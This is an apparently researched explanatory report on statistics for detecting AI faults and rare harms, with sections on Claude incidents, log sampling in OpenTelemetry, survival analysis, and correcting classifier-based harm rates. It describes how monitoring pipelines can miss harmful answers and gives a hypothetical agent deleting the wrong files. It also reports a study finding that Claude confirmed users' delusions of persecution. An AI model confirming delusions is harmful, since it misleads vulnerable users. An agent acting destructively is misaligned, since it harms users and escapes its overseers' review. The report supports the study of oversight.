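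Users also kept records. LeadDev reports on a widely shared analysis, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, which argued that Claude Code had moved away from a "research-first" approach that began with reading files. A heavy user's own logs can contain whole sessions that Anthropic's engineers may not read. These logs are good evidence that behaviour changed for that user, but they don't record changes on Anthropic's servers. They can also omit a possible cause. According to InfoQ (2026), users complained that Claude Code handed tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, and that only the most detailed logging mode showed it. An ordinary log could therefore look the same with or without such a handover.

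Another theory was that Anthropic was short of computing power and had reduced the quality of Claude's answers to use less of it. The company told Fortune (2026) that the problems had specific technical causes, and it said in both incidents that it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders cannot verify these statements from their own logs. Even a correlation between busy periods and bad answers would not prove the theory. The word-selection bug of 2025 appeared only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). If batches grew when traffic was heavy, answers could have been worse at busy times without any deliberate decision to degrade them.

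### Difference-in-differences

When a fault reaches some users and not others, or reaches them later, the unaffected users can show what would have happened without it. Difference-in-differences is the standard way to use them. It takes the change over time in the affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group:

DiD = (Ȳ affected, after − Ȳ affected, before) − (Ȳ comparison, after − Ȳ comparison, before),

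where Ȳ is the average outcome, here the share of bad answers.

Requests that came through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for running models, offer a natural comparison group because the misrouting bug affected fewer than 0.0004% of them. Anthropic does not report such a comparison, so the rates below are invented. For simplicity, the example assumes that misrouting on Anthropic's own platform rose from zero to 16% on August 29 and stayed there.

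| Platform | Bad answers before | Bad answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own | 5.0% | 7.1% | +2.1 points |
| Vertex AI | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 points |

The estimate is 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 2.1, and a comparison of the two platforms after August 29 would have given 2.6. Because only 16% of requests were misrouted, the effect on a misrouted request is 1.6 ÷ 0.16 = 10 points.

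The method rests on the parallel-trends assumption: without the fault, both groups would have changed by the same amount. With Y(0) for the outcome without the fault,

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | affected group] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison group].

The comparison works even if the groups start at different levels, for example because Vertex customers ask easier questions, as long as the gap between the platforms would have stayed the same without misrouting. Analysts can't test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe how Anthropic's own platform would have done after August 29 without it. They usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier weeks. If the groups did, the assumption is more believable, but it may still have failed later.

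Overlapping faults make this estimate unreliable. The corruption bug affected Anthropic's own platform but not Vertex. If it added 0.4 points to the rate of bad answers after August 29, the estimate would rise to 2.0 points, and the apparent effect of misrouting a request would rise to 12.5. Choosing other dates only partly helps. From August 5 to 24, misrouting was the only one of the three bugs active, but it affected so few requests that the expected effect is 0.08 points. After August 29 the effect is large, but the corruption bug continued on Sonnet 4 until September 2, and the routing fix began on September 4. That leaves about two days between them, when the word-selection bug may also have affected Sonnet 4.

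The instruction to write less poses a similar problem, because Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4.7. Users of the new model never used it without the instruction. Users who stayed with Opus 4.6 have used their model both with and without it, but they may differ from those who switched.

Misrecording who was exposed biases the estimate even when the trends are parallel. Suppose the log assigns a tenth of each platform's requests to the other platform. Then only 90% of the requests recorded under the affected platform came from it, as did 10% of those recorded under the other platform, so the estimate shrinks from 1.6 to (0.9 − 0.1) × 1.6 = 1.28 points. Such errors often come from using dates to infer exposure. An analyst who treated every Claude Code session after March 4 as medium-effort would misclassify users who had chosen another level.

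Companies often release changes and repairs in stages. Anthropic's routing fix reached its own platform and Vertex by September 16 and Amazon's Bedrock service by September 18. In a staggered rollout, groups still waiting can serve as the comparison for groups already reached, but the reverse is risky. Suppose a harmful change reaches region A in week 1 and region B in week 3, and raises bad answers by one point after a week and by three points after three weeks. Between weeks 2 and 4, B gets worse by one point and A by two. An analyst who uses A as the comparison group for B calculates 1 − 2 = −1 and concludes that the change improved B, even though it harmed both regions. Comparing each region only with regions that the change has not yet reached avoids this error.

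### Testing a system prompt line by line

Anthropic found the third cause of the 2026 complaints by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, and engineers had added an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. The investigation used a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic then withdrew the instruction.

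As in OpenAI's comparison of answers to the same task, the difference in scores could be due to chance but not to a change in users. Anthropic gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. If a model solves about 60% of 500 tasks, two independent runs with the same prompt will typically differ by around three points. With 5,000 tasks, a three-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance.

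The number of evaluations also matters. Testing a harmless line on 20 independent evaluations gives a 64% chance that at least one will show a "significant" effect at the 5% level. Both models' scores dropped on the same evaluation, which makes a chance result less likely, though perhaps not by much, since they attempted the same tasks.

Lines in a prompt can also interact, and Anthropic says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Suppose a model scores 70 with neither of two lines, 69 with either one alone, and 65 with both. Removing one line from the full prompt raises the score by four points, but adding that line to a prompt with neither lowers it by only one. Both figures are correct, but the four-point figure is the relevant one for a company deciding what to delete from the prompt it uses.

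The evidence was good enough to justify removing the sentence, because doing so has little downside. It is weaker support for the claim that the sentence explains what users noticed between April 16 and 20. Stronger support would come from the same ablation on tasks like theirs, or an A/B test on live traffic.

### Turning system logs into tables

Ablation requires a list of possible causes, and a large system has many. *From Logs to Causal Inference* (Markakis, Youngmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that helps engineers find possible causes in ordinary text logs and then estimate their effects. An early version was called Sawmill, and the version tested in the paper is called LOGos.

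LOGos first splits each log line into fixed text and changing values, such as a memory setting or a response time. It then names the values, using a language model where the surrounding text is not enough. The engineer chooses the unit of analysis, such as a user or session, and LOGos summarises all of each unit's lines in one table row.

The engineer then picks an outcome, such as slow responses. LOGos runs a regression that discards most of the other columns and ranks the rest as possible causes. The engineer, who knows the system, decides which are plausible. Once the engineer chooses a cause, LOGos finds the column whose inclusion or exclusion as a confounder would change the estimated effect the most, and prompts the engineer to judge that one first. This way the engineer doesn't have to judge every pair of columns, which would mean 14,706 pairs in a table with 172 columns.

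Testing such a tool requires systems whose true causes are known. Markakis and colleagues ran a PostgreSQL database 96 times under different settings, chosen so that runs with more working memory tended to have fewer parallel workers. Both settings affect speed, so each confounds the other's effect. They also planted a fault in a real company's log that gave users of one iPhone software version more errors, and generated purely artificial logs. They compared LOGos with a simpler regression method and with GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The ranking scores are higher when true causes are nearer the top of the list.

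| Log | Ranking score of LOGos, relative to simple regression | Relative to GPT-4o mini | Questions to the engineer: LOGos / regression / GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 1.08 times | 1.54 times | 2 / 5 / 11 |
| Company log with planted fault | 1.28 times | 18 times | not tested |
| Artificial | 1.66 times | 13.47 times | 2 / 3.2 / 33.7 |

On the PostgreSQL log, none of the 29 configurations of fully automatic methods for discovering causes recovered the known links between the two settings and speed. Sixteen stopped with errors, six ran out of time, two found no relationships at all, and the other five missed those links. One reason is that log columns often determine one another. A session number determines every setting in that session, much as a Claude Code version number determines the default effort and the system prompt.

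LOGos ranked only slightly better than simple regression on the database log, and its question counts are based on an engineer who always answers correctly. It also depends on what the log contains. In the Claude incidents, a table could have had columns for server, model, release and hour, but the column for bad answers would have been mostly empty. The method also assumes that what happens to one unit does not affect another. This may not hold for requests that share a batch, and the word-selection bug depended on batch size.

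### Language models as investigators

Engineers now often give the logs directly to a language model. In a 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie described doing this on Anthropic's reliability team, which keeps Claude running. Palcuie rated Claude as superhuman at gathering evidence. When asked on New Year's Eve about a rise in server errors, Claude found that the failing requests each contained 22 images, traced them to about 200 accounts, and then found about 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud, whereas Palcuie would have filed the errors as a software bug.

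Claude was less successful at explaining the evidence. Its servers use a KV cache to store intermediate results from text they have already processed. When that cache fails, the servers must process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double as errors appear, and both later fall together. The loss of the cache had caused both, but each time Claude saw the graph, it concluded that demand had risen and that Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected Claude six or seven times. A written note could fix this particular mistake, but Palcuie expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations.

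This is one engineer's experience with the models of early 2026, not a measured error rate, and later models may do better. When Anthropic gave the code behind the deletion bug to its automated reviewer, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not, although a test on one known bug doesn't measure false alarms. But part of the difficulty comes from the data. A graph of requests and errors looks the same whether customers sent more requests or a failed cache created the extra ones, so even a perfect reasoner would need another measurement, such as how often the cache was in use. Adding servers would not identify the cause either, because extra capacity could reduce the errors in both cases.

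Claude does better when a recent change has a direct and complete effect. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 software tests had stopped running. Claude found that they had disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning. For harder cases, Palcuie's team keeps a list of major changes across the company and asks Claude which ones happened during an incident. Palcuie treats the changes Claude identifies as possible causes. If a change is easy to undo, the team undoes it and checks whether the errors stop.

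## Sampled and truncated traces in OpenTelemetry pipelines

In the Claude incidents, server logs could show where a request had gone. Keeping such a record of every request is too expensive for many large services, so their software discards most records. The rule for choosing which records to keep affects every later comparison. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens inside running software, is a useful case because its rules are public and include conventions for language models.

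### Traces and what they contain

OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines a trace as the path of one request through an application. Each trace consists of spans, one for each piece of work. When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the root span might cover the whole request, with child spans for a safety check, a document search and the call to the model. Each span has a start and end time, the identifier of its trace, and attributes, which are labelled values such as the model's name. A conversation of 60 turns, each with a message and a reply, would usually produce 60 traces. Applications can link them by adding a conversation identifier.

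OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing system prompts, user messages or model outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are sensitive and often large. The conventions are still in development, but TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, also describes content capture as opt-in under the current version. By contrast, the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs unless the developer turns this off. Whether a log contains a harmful answer may therefore depend on which library the developer chose.

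A trace that omits the text of prompts and answers can still include the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the number of tokens (word fragments that models process) and the reason the model stopped writing. Investigators can use these fields to examine several possible causes of a harmful answer, but they can't read the answer itself. For live services, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting a reference to it in the trace.

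### Head and tail sampling

Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, before anyone knows how the request will turn out. The usual method uses a random number R between 0 and 2⁵⁶, normally part of the trace's identifier. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* gives the rule. To keep a share p of traces, the software sets a threshold

T = (1 − p) × 2⁵⁶

and keeps the trace if R ≥ T. Every component that handles the request uses the same R, so components with the same threshold make the same decision. If they have different thresholds, a trace can survive with some of its spans missing. In an example from OpenTelemetry, a website's front end keeps every span, its storage service one in ten and its cache one in a thousand. Only one trace in a thousand is then complete, and a missing storage span doesn't show that the request never reached storage.

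Head sampling discards rare faults at the same rate as everything else. At a 1% sampling rate, a fault that affects 500 requests leaves about five traces. Tail sampling waits until all or most of a trace's spans have arrived, and can then keep every trace with an error, every slow one, and a small random share of the rest. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, larger systems that have to sample almost always need tail sampling. However, whether an analyst has a record of a request then depends partly on the request's outcome.

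### Comparing two versions after tail sampling

Suppose a service runs two versions of a model, and a safety filter flags traces with suspicious answers. It flags 0.1% of the old version's traces and 0.2% of the new version's. The tail sampler keeps all flagged traces and a random 1% of the others.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| All traces | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Flagged traces, all kept | 500 | 1,000 |
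| Unflagged traces | 499,500 | 499,000 |
| Unflagged traces kept | 4,995 | 4,990 |
| Flagged share of kept traces | 9.1% | 16.7% |

An analyst who treated the kept traces as a representative sample would overestimate both flag rates more than eightyfold. The ratio between the two versions' rates would be less distorted, at 1.83 (16.7 ÷ 9.1) instead of 2.

The odds, meaning flagged traces divided by unflagged ones, behave better. Among the kept traces they are 500 ÷ 4,995 for the old version and 1,000 ÷ 4,990 for the new one, and the ratio of the two is 2.00, the same as in the full data. To see why, let p be a version's true flag rate, π₁ the probability of keeping a flagged trace, and π₀ the probability of keeping an unflagged one. Then

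odds among kept traces = pπ₁ ÷ ((1 − p)π₀) = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × (π₁ ÷ π₀).

Sampling multiplies each version's odds by π₁ ÷ π₀, which is 100 for both, so this factor cancels in the ratio of the two versions' odds. It does not cancel in the ratio of their flagged shares, where each share is pπ₁ ÷ (pπ₁ + (1 − p)π₀). The new version's extra flagged traces also raise its total of kept traces from 5,495 to 5,990, so the ratio of shares is 2 × 5,495 ÷ 5,990 = 1.83 rather than 2.

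Case-control studies rely on the same property of the odds ratio, which approximates the ratio of rates when the outcome is rare. But like the rate ratio for goblins, an odds ratio doesn't show how common the outcome is.

Recovering the rates themselves requires weights. The analyst counts each kept trace 1/π times, where π was its probability of being in the sample. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls this number the adjusted count, and statisticians call the method inverse-probability weighting. With Yᵢ = 1 for a flagged trace and 0 for an unflagged one,

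estimated rate = Σ(Yᵢ/πᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/πᵢ),

where both sums run over the kept traces. Flagged traces have a weight of 1 and unflagged ones a weight of 100. This gives 500 ÷ (500 + 499,500) = 0.1% for the old version and 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 499,000) = 0.2% for the new one. It works because a trace with a one-in-100 chance of surviving counts 100 times when it does survive, and so counts once on average.

With the right weights, tail sampling loses very little information. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.79 to 2.24, while keeping all million traces would give 1.80 to 2.23. A plain 1% sample takes nearly as much storage but would contain only about five flagged traces from the old version and ten from the new one, so its interval would run from roughly 0.7 to 5.9.

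The odds ratio is no longer reliable without weights if the sampler keeps traces from the two versions at different rates. For example, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping more traces from a newly deployed service, which is sensible for debugging. But suppose the sampler keeps 5% of the new version's unflagged traces and still 1% of the old version's. The flagged share for the new version falls to 3.9% and the odds ratio to 0.40, so the new version looks much safer even though it produces twice as many flags. Giving its unflagged traces a weight of 20 corrects this.

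A sampler that keeps traces for several reasons can also make unrelated properties look related. Suppose that 1% of a million requests are slow and 1% are flagged, and that the two are unrelated. The sampler keeps all slow traces, all flagged ones and 1% of the rest. Of the 10,000 slow traces, 100 (1%) are flagged. Of the 19,701 fast traces in the sample, 9,900 (50%) are flagged, because the sampler kept every flagged fast trace but only 1% of the unflagged ones. An analyst might conclude that slow answers are safer. Weighting the fast, unflagged traces by 100 brings the flag rate for fast answers back to 1%.

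### When the weights are wrong

The weight has to account for every sampling step. In OpenTelemetry's design, each trace carries its sampling threshold, and any step with an unknown probability must erase that threshold so that nobody relies on it. The standard tail sampler does not yet update the threshold by default, and OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* describes updating it as an early-stage feature that engineers have to switch on. Without that feature, a trace may carry only the threshold from an earlier head-sampling step. If that step kept 10% of traces and the tail sampler then kept 1% of the unflagged ones, each remaining unflagged trace should have a weight of 1,000, but the threshold it carries would give 10.

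Another optional feature records which rule kept a trace, but an analyst can easily misuse it. A flagged trace may also fall into the random 1%, but its probability of being kept is still 1 because the flag alone is enough to keep it. If the log records the random rule for such traces and the analyst therefore gives each a weight of 100, about five of the old version's 500 flagged traces will together count as 500, and the estimated flag rate will nearly double.

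Sampling probabilities can also change over time. *Bringing the Most Advanced Sampling to the OpenTelemetry Collector*, by the monitoring company Honeycomb, describes a sampler that recalculates its rates every 15 seconds by default and keeps a larger share of the less common kinds of request. The sampler writes each rate into the trace, but analysts can use it for weighting only if later systems preserve it. Suppose heavy traffic after a launch means that only 0.5% of the new version's unflagged traces are kept. An analyst who still assumes 1% would estimate a flag rate of 0.4% and conclude that the new version had quadrupled the rate, when it had only doubled.

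Some traces are lost before the sampler decides whether to keep them. According to the standard sampler's documentation, pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the sampler by default waits 30 seconds before deciding on a trace and holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. When the memory is full, each new trace replaces the oldest. Above about 1,667 new traces per second (50,000 ÷ 30), the sampler therefore starts losing traces before deciding on them. Engineers can also set a maximum trace size, and the sampler immediately drops any trace that exceeds it.

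The estimated rates stay roughly correct if the losses are unrelated to the flag, but losses due to size may bias them, because a harmful answer may come from an unusually long exchange. If the size limit removes 40% of the new version's flagged traces and hardly any others, the weighted flag rate falls from 0.2% to 0.12%. The sampler counts the traces it drops, which can alert an analyst to the problem, but the count doesn't show how many were flagged.

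The 30-second wait is also short for AI agents, which may work on a task for much longer. Suppose an agent's first steps look harmless, the sampler discards the trace, and the agent deletes the wrong files in the ninth minute. If the sampler still has its decision in memory, it discards the late span too. Otherwise, by default, it treats the late span as a new trace. It may then keep the record of the deletion but not the steps that led to it, which an investigator would need to find the cause.

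The weights recover the rate of flags, which equals the rate of harm only if the filter makes no mistakes. The simplest filter keeps traces with an error status, but it would miss a dangerously wrong answer about painkillers because the request completed normally. The random 1% sample can help estimate how many harmful answers the filter misses. If it misses 300, about three will be in the sample, each with a weight of 100. People who read the sample would estimate the number correctly on average, but with a standard error of about 173. If the sampler kept only flagged traces, it would discard all the missed harms, and weighting could not correct for them.

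### Missing text within a trace

A kept trace may still be incomplete. *Common specification concepts* from OpenTelemetry sets no default limit on the length of an attribute, but developers can set one, and the software must then cut longer text to fit. It also sets a default limit of 128 attributes per record, and the software discards any beyond that, so a harm label that a classifier adds last could be lost. The software may log a warning when it cuts or discards something, but it doesn't have to.

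Under OpenTelemetry's conventions for language models, the recorded input is the chat history in the order the model received it. Cutting off the end of this text removes the most recent turns, including the message the model was answering. Token counts can reveal such a cut. If a trace lists an input count of 10,000 tokens but contains only about 2,000 tokens of text, most of the conversation is missing.

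### Survival curves by turn

Suppose that every turn of a conversation has a 0.1% chance of producing its first harmful answer. The risk over t turns is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵗ,

or 5.8% for a 60-turn conversation. If the log holds only the first 20 turns, it shows harm in 2.0% of these conversations. The other 98% may look harmless, but the analyst knows only that nothing harmful happened in the first 20 turns. Statisticians call such records censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study alive, and they developed survival analysis to deal with it.

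The basic method is to calculate the risk at each turn using only the conversations still on record at that turn. Let nₜ be the number of conversations that are on record at turn t and have had no harm before it, and let dₜ be the number with their first harm at that turn. The estimated share of conversations still free of harm after turn t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

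This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, and a plot of S(t) against t is a survival curve. In this example, 10,000 conversations each have 60 turns, and the log cuts off a random half of them after turn 20. The table groups the turns in blocks of 20.

| Turns | On record and harmless so far | First harms | Risk in this block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 10,000 | 198 | 1.98% |
| 21–40 | 4,901 | 97 | 1.98% |
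| 41–60 | 4,804 | 95 | 1.98% |

The log contains 390 harmful conversations, or 3.9%. The survival curve gives the correct figure, 1 − 0.9802³ = 5.8%, because the conversations with full records represent those with truncated records.

The analyst also has to know why each record stops. If a user leaves after turn 12, the record is complete and no harm can follow. An analyst who treats that conversation as censored would instead be estimating how much harm would occur if every user stayed for 60 turns.

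### Weighting for censoring

The survival curve assumes that conversations truncated at any given turn have the same future risk as those the log continues to record. A character limit would probably violate this assumption, because it truncates conversations with long messages after fewer turns, and these conversations may be riskier.

Suppose half of 10,000 conversations have short messages and a 0.05% risk of harm per turn, while the other half have long messages and a 0.15% risk. The log keeps all 60 turns of every short-message conversation but cuts off four-fifths of the long-message ones after turn 20, chosen independently of their future risk. The true average risk over 60 turns is 5.8%, but the log shows harm in only 3.5% of conversations. An ordinary survival curve gives 4.5%, which is still too low because most of the conversations remaining after turn 20 are the safer, short-message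 ones.

Inverse-probability weighting can correct this too. At each turn, the analyst weights each conversation still on record by one over the probability that its record has not yet been cut off, given everything the log shows about it up to then. After turn 20, each remaining long-message conversation gets a weight of 5, so it represents itself and four that were cut off. The weighted curve gives 5.8%. The analyst usually has to estimate these probabilities from the log, whereas an engineer sets the sampling probabilities. The correction works only if the log records whatever makes the cut conversations riskier.

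### Risk after the cut

Neither method works if truncation depends on something the log doesn't show. Say the risk is again 0.1% per turn, but half of all harmful answers are so long that they exceed the limit and end the record before the log stores them. The estimated risk would then be 0.05% per turn, and the survival curve would give 3.0% over 60 turns instead of 5.8%. Weighting by earlier message length wouldn't help if nothing before the harmful answer distinguishes these conversations.

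The problem is worse if the log cuts off every conversation after turn 20, because there are no later records to give more weight to. This can reverse a comparison between versions, even in a properly randomised A/B test. Suppose version A has a risk of 0.1% at every turn, while version B has a risk of 0.05% for the first 20 turns and 0.2% afterwards, perhaps because it follows its safety instructions less reliably in long conversations.

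| | Harm by turn 20 | Harm by turn 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Version B | 1.0% | 8.6% |

The log shows that B halves the risk over the first 20 turns. If an analyst extended the two curves to turn 60 by assuming that each version's risk stays constant, the result would still favor B. Without an assumption about later turns, the log shows only that the 60-turn risk is at least 2.0% for A and at least 1.0% for B.

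A company can avoid this by storing a small random share of conversations in full. It would have to sample whole conversations, because sampling 1% of traces independently would almost never capture all 60 turns of one. OpenTelemetry allows several traces to share the same random number, so a service could keep or drop all of a conversation's turns together. With 1,000 complete conversations from each version, the company would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that B is more harmful over 60 turns.

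## Counting rare harms in Claude conversations with an imperfect classifier

Complete conversation records help researchers study harm only if someone can tell which conversations were harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a kind of harm that is rare, hard to define, and sometimes unnoticed by the person it affects.

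### What the study counted

Sharma and colleagues call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study measures the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation could lead to it. The study rates three kinds of potential (reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion) as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, while confirming a user's delusion about a government plot is severe. The study also rates four factors that may make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or attachment to Claude.

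The 1,499,397 conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and described what happened in them. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers worked from the ratings and summaries and did not read these conversations.

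Anthropic puts the rates of severe cases at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. The reality distortion rate is 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. Its usual 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.072% to 0.080%, but it covers only random sampling error and is calculated as if all of Opus's labels were correct.

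### Checking the classifier against people

To test the labels, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. The 50 conversations came from feedback data, which users share with Anthropic when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues included many that an early classifier had rated severe, because severe cases are rare.

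This is reasonable evidence that Opus understood the scales, but much weaker evidence about the severe rate. Agreement within one level counts a moderate conversation labelled severe as a success. Opus rated about 1 in 245 conversations as moderate for reality distortion, five times as many as it rated severe. If that moderate rate is about right and Opus mislabels a tenth of moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe flags.

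The test also doesn't give the classifier's sensitivity or specificity for severe cases, and 50 conversations are too few to measure specificity precisely. Even if all 50 had been harmless and Opus had flagged none, the true false-flag rate could still be nearly 6%.

The first filter also adds errors. On 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku discarded 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three kinds of potential. That figure assumes Opus's ratings are correct, so it leaves out anything both models missed.

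The summaries showed one systematic mistake. The scale for authority projection was meant to find users who treat Claude as a master or guide, but the second most common pattern among the conversations Opus flagged was the reverse, in which users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such errors and warn against treating their rates as precise estimates.

### Correcting a rate for misclassification

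Write θ for the true rate of harm, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A classifier flags a share Se of the harmful conversations and a share 1 − Sp of the others, so the observed rate of flags is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp) = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works for any classifier that does better than chance (Se + Sp > 1), but only for yes-or-no labels. Errors in continuous variables, such as noisy counts, need other corrections.

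Suppose severe reality distortion truly occurs in 0.077% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, and a classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. The table shows what it would flag in a million conversations, and in another million with twice the rate of harm.

| True rate | Severe conversations flagged | Other conversations flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077% | 616 of 770 | 999 of 999,230 | 1,615 |
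| 0.154% | 1,232 of 1,540 | 998 of 998,460 | 2,230 |

About 62% of the flags in the first row are false, although the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand. Harmless conversations are so common that even this small error rate produces more false flags than correct ones. The correction recovers the true rate of harm: (0.1615% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.799 = 0.077%.

The doubling of harm appears as a rise of only 1.38 times (2,230 ÷ 1,615), because the number of false flags stays almost constant. The difference between the two rates survives much better. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions of a model, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

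p₂ − p₁ = (θ₂ − θ₁) × (Se + Sp − 1).

Here the classifier produces 615 extra flags per million, equal to about 80% of the 770 extra harmful conversations. An analyst comparing two versions in an A/B test can therefore get a useful estimate of the difference without knowing specificity precisely, as long as it is the same for both.

Anthropic's own figure depends heavily on specificity. The observed rate was 0.076%, so the specificity of the whole process must have been at least about 99.924%, because a lower specificity would have produced more false flags than the total number of flags observed. Above that limit, the same observed rate is consistent with very different true rates depending on the specificity, assuming a sensitivity of 80%.

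| Specificity | True rate implied by an observed 0.076% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.095% |
| 99.99% | 0.083% |
| 99.95% | 0.033% |
| 99.924% | 0 |

The first filter makes such specificities easier to reach, because it passed only 110,233 conversations to Opus. If Opus had wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, the errors would account for about 1,100 of its 1,140 flags. It is unlikely that so many were false, since the summaries describe detailed and repeated patterns, such as Claude answering "CONFIRMED" to claims of persecution. But it would be unsurprising if the true rate were half the published rate, or somewhat above the published rate.

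### When error rates differ between versions

Suppose two versions of a model have the same rate of harmful conversations, 0.077%, and the classifier's sensitivity is 80% for both. The newer version writes more warmly, and the classifier sometimes mistakes warmth for agreement with a delusion, so its specificity is 99.95% on the old version's conversations and 99.90% on the new one's. The classifier flags 0.112% of the old version's conversations and 0.162% of the new version's. This 45% increase comes entirely from additional false positives.

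The correction enlarges the false rise if the analyst measured specificity only on the old version and uses 99.95% for both. The estimate for the old version is then correct, at 0.077%, but the estimate for the new one is 0.139%, so the false rise grows from 45% to 81%. A difference in specificity can also hide a real change. If harm doubles while specificity improves from 99.90% to 99.95%, the rate of flags rises by only 7%.

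Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure in real data. A language model judged two small models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw grades made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased this apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was especially poor at recognising Gemma 3's wrong answers.

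Fiedler recommends measuring Se + Sp − 1 separately for each model and distrusting a shared correction when the values differ. This is sensible for common outcomes but can miss the problem when harms are rare. In the warmer-model example, the two values are nearly identical (0.7995 and 0.7990), yet the comparison is badly wrong. For rare harms, it is better to compare the difference in false-flag rates, here 0.05 percentage points, with the rate of harm itself, here 0.077%.

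### What validation costs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correction. If the log contains n conversations, and people have separately labelled m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)².

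The first term shrinks as the log grows, but the others depend on how many conversations people have labelled. When harm is rare, θ² is tiny and (1 − θ)² is almost 1, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. At a true rate of 0.077%, labelling a hundred harmful conversations is enough to make the third term about as small as the first term for a log of 1.5 million conversations.

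Specificity is much more expensive to measure. Its standard error is the square root of Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀. With 1,000 labelled harmless conversations and a specificity of 99.9%, that is 0.1 percentage points, which is larger than the rate of harm. Reducing it to 0.005 points requires

m₀ = 0.999 × 0.001 ÷ 0.00005² ≈ 400,000

labelled harmless conversations. Even then, the uncertainty about specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 0.006 points, or about 8% of its value. At two minutes per conversation, the labelling would take one person more than 13,000 hours. Comparing two versions whose specificity may differ would double the work.

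### Letting people check a random subset

There are cheaper ways to use human labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, starts from the classifier's rate over the whole log and adds the average error that people find in a random subset:

estimated rate = (classifier's rate in the whole log) + (human rate in the subset − classifier's rate in the subset).

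For a fairly common behaviour such as flattery, a classifier might flag 10% of a million conversations. People label a random 2,000 of these conversations and find flattery in 160 (8%), while the classifier flags 210 of the same 2,000 (10.5%). The estimated rate is 10 + 8 − 10.5 = 7.5%. This doesn't require knowing the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, because the subset shows its net error directly. If 145 of the classifier's 210 flags in the subset were right, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. It would be 0.61 with the human labels alone, so the machine labels reduce the error almost as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

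With a poor classifier, the method can be less precise than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the machine labels' contribution by a number λ, chosen from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. For flattery the best λ is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 0.39 points. For the classifier whose flags are 62% false, the best λ is about 0.4, which gives a variance about 30% lower than human labels alone. The original method would have a variance about 50% higher than human labels alone with that classifier.

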